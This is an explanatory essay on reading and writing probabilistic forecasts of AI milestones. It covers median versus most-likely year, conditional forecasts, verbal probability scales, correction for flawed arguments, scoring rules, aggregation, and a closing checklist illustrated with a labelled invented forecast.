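The most likely year in the combined forecast is 2027, with a 21% chance, followed by 2028 with about 17%. If the remaining probability is spread evenly between the listed dates, 2029 and 2030 have about 11% each, and the years after that about 4% each. Even the best single-year guess, 2027, would be wrong about four times in five. The most likely year comes well before the median because the forecast has a long tail of late dates but can't extend into the past.

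Journalists have confused a forecast's most likely year with its median. By January 2026, several newspapers had reported a large delay in the forecasts of the group behind *AI 2027*. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the newspapers had compared the group's old most likely year, 2027, with medians and similar middle values from its new forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, so counting from 2027 made the change look about a year larger. The group concedes that it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently.

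The philosopher Toby Ord uses Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for top-expert-dominating AI as an example in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord warns that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

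### Putting a probability on the condition

Many published forecasts apply only if some condition holds. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The AI Futures Project's August forecasts had assumed that developers would go as fast as technically feasible. A funding crash would arguably violate the August condition but not the November one, so even forecasts from the same group may not be directly comparable.

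To get an overall probability, the forecaster needs s, the chance that the slowdown happens:

overall chance = (1 − s) × chance without a slowdown + s × chance with one

Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* reports the view of a panel at the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The panel gave a 19% chance (s) that a deliberate slowdown, voluntary or compulsory, would delay top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) by a year or more. The AI Futures Project had given TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. A delay of a year or more would push any 2027 arrival into 2028 or later, so a 50% chance of arrival in 2027 becomes 0.81 × 50%, or about 41%, and the AI Futures Project's range becomes 28% to 53%. Shorter delays would lower these figures a little further.

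Oscar estimates that the panel's figures move the project's median back by seven to nine months. That estimate assumes a slowdown is equally likely however fast AI improves, which may be wrong. Rapid progress could frighten governments into acting, or happen too quickly for them to respond. A forecaster should also avoid counting the same slowdown twice. Multiplying the invented forecast's 21% by 0.81 would do this, because one of its scenarios already includes deliberate slowdowns.

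The condition needs its own test, agreed in advance. If "substantial" is undefined, a forecaster whose date passes can point to some new law and call the forecast void. A usable condition might be "no law or agreement cuts the compute of the three largest developers by half for six months".

### What "likely" and "near-certain" mean to readers

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, defines probability words in its *Analytic Standards* (2015).

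| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Most readers don't know this scale or look it up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. With words alone, people's ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. Printing the official range in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66%. A link to the full table raised it only to 39%, and fewer than half of the people given the link clicked it. When asked about the phrase "almost certainly" on its own, people put it lower than the official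 95% to 99%.

"Likely" causes a further problem when the forecast is of a date, because people call the peak of a distribution "likely" even when its probability is low. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) found this across six studies with 2,228 people in *What is a "likely" amount?* For example, they showed people a bell-shaped curve of possible costs for a Norwegian road, then asked some to complete a sentence giving the "likely" costs and others to complete the same sentence for the "most likely" costs. The two groups gave nearly identical ranges, each about £45 million wide, while the middle 70% of the original estimate was £70 million wide. Someone using "likely" this way could describe the invented forecast as "likely in 2027", although its chance for that year is 21%, near the bottom of the official "unlikely" band.

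On the official scale, "near-certain" should mean a probability of at least 95%. No combined figure in the invented forecast comes close. The acceleration scenario gives 97% by 2035, but that figure is enough only for someone already sure of that scenario. If a forecaster drops the present-trend scenario and splits all the weight between acceleration and slowdown, they can give the slowdown no more than about 4% and still reach 95% by 2035. Anyone who calls the event near-certain by then must believe either that the combined chance of a crash, a chip shortage, a research plateau or a political ban is below that limit, or that the event would happen despite them.

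In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI comparable to a country of highly intelligent people would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". He may not have had the official scale in mind. Because he didn't give a number, readers can't tell whether he meant 95% or, say, 80%, which would imply four times the chance of being wrong.

ODNI also tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A forecaster can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but may have little confidence in their estimate that AI has a 50% chance of achieving some feat by 2030, and may expect next month's evidence to change it.

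### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

A forecaster may have an argument that really does imply 99%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why that isn't enough to justify saying 99%. The argument gives the probability of the event if the argument is sound, and it might not be. With X for the event and A for the argument being sound,

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

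Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with tiny risks, such as the chance that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth. Suppose a report's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. They note that the same reasoning lowers very high estimates.

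Take a forecaster whose argument gives an AI milestone a 99% chance. They think the argument is 90% likely to be sound, and without it they would put the chance at 60%:

0.99 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10 ≈ 95%

Refining the argument would hardly raise the forecast, which would be only 96% even if the argument implied 100%. To go higher, the forecaster would need to become more confident that the argument is sound or find other reasons to expect the event.

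Allowing a 10% chance that an argument has a serious flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues divide the ways of going wrong into a bad theory, a bad model and a bad calculation. If each part is 97% likely to be right given the parts before it, the whole argument is only about 91% likely to be sound. They cite an audit that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets, and in AI forecasting, a spreadsheet mistake was behind Armstrong and Sotala's claim about experts. The doubt may also concern a single assumption. Tadepalli notes that people who expect a long wait usually reject the AI Futures Project's assumption that a superhuman AI researcher leads to expertise in every other field through AI research alone. A reader who gives that assumption a 70% chance can't accept the project's figures for the broader milestone as they stand.

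A second, independent argument reduces the risk of relying on a flawed one. This is Ord and colleagues' reply to the objection that if every argument might be flawed, including theirs, nobody could ever be sure of anything. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, there is only a 1% chance that both are flawed. But arguments about AI are seldom this independent. Trends in revenue, benchmark scores and chip orders all depend on the same few companies.

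The correction matters much less for moderate forecasts. If the argument had implied 65% instead of 99%, allowing for error would have changed the answer by half a percentage point. The correction also doesn't always make a forecast later. In January 2026, Eli Lifland's forecast for automated coding was about a year and a half later than that of his group's December 2025 model, but his forecast for AI matching top experts was about a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model left out some ways that AI would speed up progress.

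### Two scoring rules

Once the deadline passes, a scoring rule turns the forecast into a penalty. The Brier score, which Tetlock and colleagues used, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

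| Stated chance | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

Both rules reward honesty. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the average Brier score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

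which is smallest when q equals p. The average logarithmic score is smallest at the same point.

The rules differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence. Under the logarithmic score, saying 99% instead of 90% reduces a forecaster's penalty by about 0.095 if the event happens and increases it by about 2.30 if it doesn't. Saying 99% therefore gives a better expected score only if the event is more than 24 times as likely to happen as not, a true chance above about 96%. Under the Brier score the threshold is 94.5%. The forecaster whose 99% argument came out at 95% should say 95%. If they could say only 90% or 99%, 99% would have a slightly better expected score under the Brier rule, and 90% would do better under the logarithmic rule.

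The choice of scoring rule can also change how large a miss looks. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI's gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad, and experts gave 8.6%. Their Brier scores on that question would be 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible. Their logarithmic scores would be 3.8 and 2.5, a much wider gap, because the experts had given the result almost four times the probability.

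A timing forecast gets one Brier score per date. If the superhuman AI researcher arrived in mid-2028, the combined forecast would score 0.05, 0.38, 0.15 and 0.03, an average of 0.15. Because all four scores depend on the same arrival date, they are far from four independent tests of the forecaster.

### When twenty questions are really two

Different AI questions overlap too, as the four main AI tests in the 2022 tournament did. A simple formula shows how much the overlap matters.

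If n questions have equally correlated outcomes, with correlation r, then as evidence about average accuracy they are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent questions. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.9, and adding more questions of the same kind can never bring the total above two. If the correlation is 0.2, they are worth about four.

A forecaster learns more from questions whose answers depend on different things. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence covered public opinion as well as benchmarks and revenue. She expected optimists about AI to outnumber pessimists by four percentage points in December, with a 20th percentile of −10 and an 80th of +8. She could get all her benchmarks right and still be far off on public opinion. Forecasts made in different years help even more, because a single surprising year can't determine how all of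 them turn out.

### Combining forecasters

Taking the median of a group's forecasts improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament, and some kind of average is usually a good starting point. But people should average the probabilities for each date rather than the dates themselves, because this preserves the disagreement between forecasts. The invented scenarios reach even odds at the end of 2027, 2029 and 2035, and averaging those dates would reduce them to a single one, early 2031. Ord suggests combining experts' forecasts by averaging probabilities too. He thinks a reasonable approach would be to mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI whose median for the automation of remote work is 2045.

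A consensus deserves more confidence when the forecasters relied on independent evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each reaches 80% after seeing some evidence. If they saw the same evidence, the combined forecast should be 80%. If they saw independent evidence, each piece multiplies the odds by four, giving 16 to 1, or 94%. Forecasters who all moved their dates after reading METR's assessment of Anthropic are much closer to the shared-evidence case. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI labs share social networks and incentives, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

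Nobody knows how much weight to give different kinds of forecaster. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for preferring either AI researchers, who know the technology, or superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting, on AGI. Equal weights are a sensible default and guard against choosing the group whose answer one already liked, though a group with a clearly better record on similar questions deserves more weight.

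### Precise enough to use

The 21% for 2027 is the rounded sum of 1.25, 7.5 and 12.5 percentage points. A modest change of weights would turn it into 15%, so "about one in five" is as precise as the inputs allow. Since Carlini's readers gave ranges that were far too narrow, most forecasters should widen theirs too.

A vague forecast such as "AGI could come at any time" can never be wrong, but it gives nobody a reason to do anything. Ord thinks a good summary of Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast is that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will come, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. That is better than "four years", but Ord's breakdown of the same forecast is better still because a civil servant could use it to plan. It gives a 28% chance during the current presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later.

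Ord also warns officials not to use wide uncertainty as an excuse to pick whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't act as if it won't erupt just because that is more likely.

Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to use forecasts as military planners use scenarios, by preparing for the ones that are plausible and serious without first agreeing on their probabilities. They rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific dates as weak ones. This is good advice when preparation is cheap, but the more it costs, the more the probabilities matter. Suppose a company can spend $1 million now to avoid a $10 million loss if the event comes by the end of 2027. The expected saving is about $2.1 million with the original weights and $1.5 million with the revised ones, so the company should spend the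 money whichever weights are right. If the preparation cost $1.8 million, it would be worthwhile only with the original weights, and the company would have to decide which set to use.

The same reasoning applies to slow projects. In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says the risk of AI arriving first might cut a five-year project's expected value by a fifth or even a half. The project would still be worthwhile if it could do ten times as much good as a quick one. The cut is larger under the invented forecast. A project that does good only if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2030 keeps about 39% of its value, so it has to be about 2.6 times as good as one that does good immediately.

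Decision-makers also need to know what their own choices would change. A minister who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a new policy would make it 10% or 30%. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how the forecast dates would change under different levels of investment or different international agreements. They also recommend timing each policy according to the evidence it depends on. Security measures should follow demonstrations of dangerous abilities, even before a product is on sale. Help for displaced workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs, provided governments build the programmes beforehand.

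They suggest triggers for rethinking plans that assume a long wait, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or largely automating more than half of AI research. They are warier of automatic responses, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once sounded dramatic without much change in policy. A trigger for a review is easier to defend than one for a particular law, because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which it will be met.

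### A finished forecast and a checklist

Put together, the invented forecast might read:

> The forecast on 5 December 2026 is that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher existing is about 21% by the end of 2027, 39% by the end of 2028, 61% by the end of 2030 and 82% by the end of 2035. These figures allow for slowdowns of every kind, including deliberate ones. If the chance of a slowdown were 40% instead of 25%, and the chance of acceleration were 10% instead of 25%, the figures would be 15%, 29%, 52% and 75%. Five named judges will decide each January whether such a researcher exists. A new forecast will follow if two leading models in a row fall below the current trend, or if outside auditors confirm that AI has doubled the pace of research at a second company.

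Someone writing a forecast like this, or deciding whether to rely on one, can check the following:

1. **The event.** Could people who disagree about AI still agree on whether it had happened?
2. **The dates.** Are there probabilities for at least one early date and one late one? If the forecast gives a single year, is that the median or the most likely year?
3. **The conditions.** What must hold for the forecast to apply, how likely is that, and who decides whether it held?
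4. **The words.** Does a number stand beside every "likely" and "near-certain"?
5. **The argument.** How likely is it to be unsound, and what would the forecaster believe without it? Any figure above 95% needs a very good answer.
6. **The weakest input.** Which assumption moves the dates most, and where do they go if it changes?
7. **Consistency.** Is a harder milestone ever more likely than an easier one that it requires? In January 2026, Cotra gave nearly full automation of AI research a 10% chance by the end of the year, and AI better than top experts in every field 5%. She expected the second to come mainly through the first, so the order makes sense.
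8. **Revisions.** What evidence would change the forecast, and are the forecaster's earlier versions still public, with reasons for each change?
9. **The score.** Did the forecaster choose the scoring rule and a simple rival forecast in advance, and how many separate causes lie behind the questions?
10. **The use.** Who would do something different if the probability were half as large?
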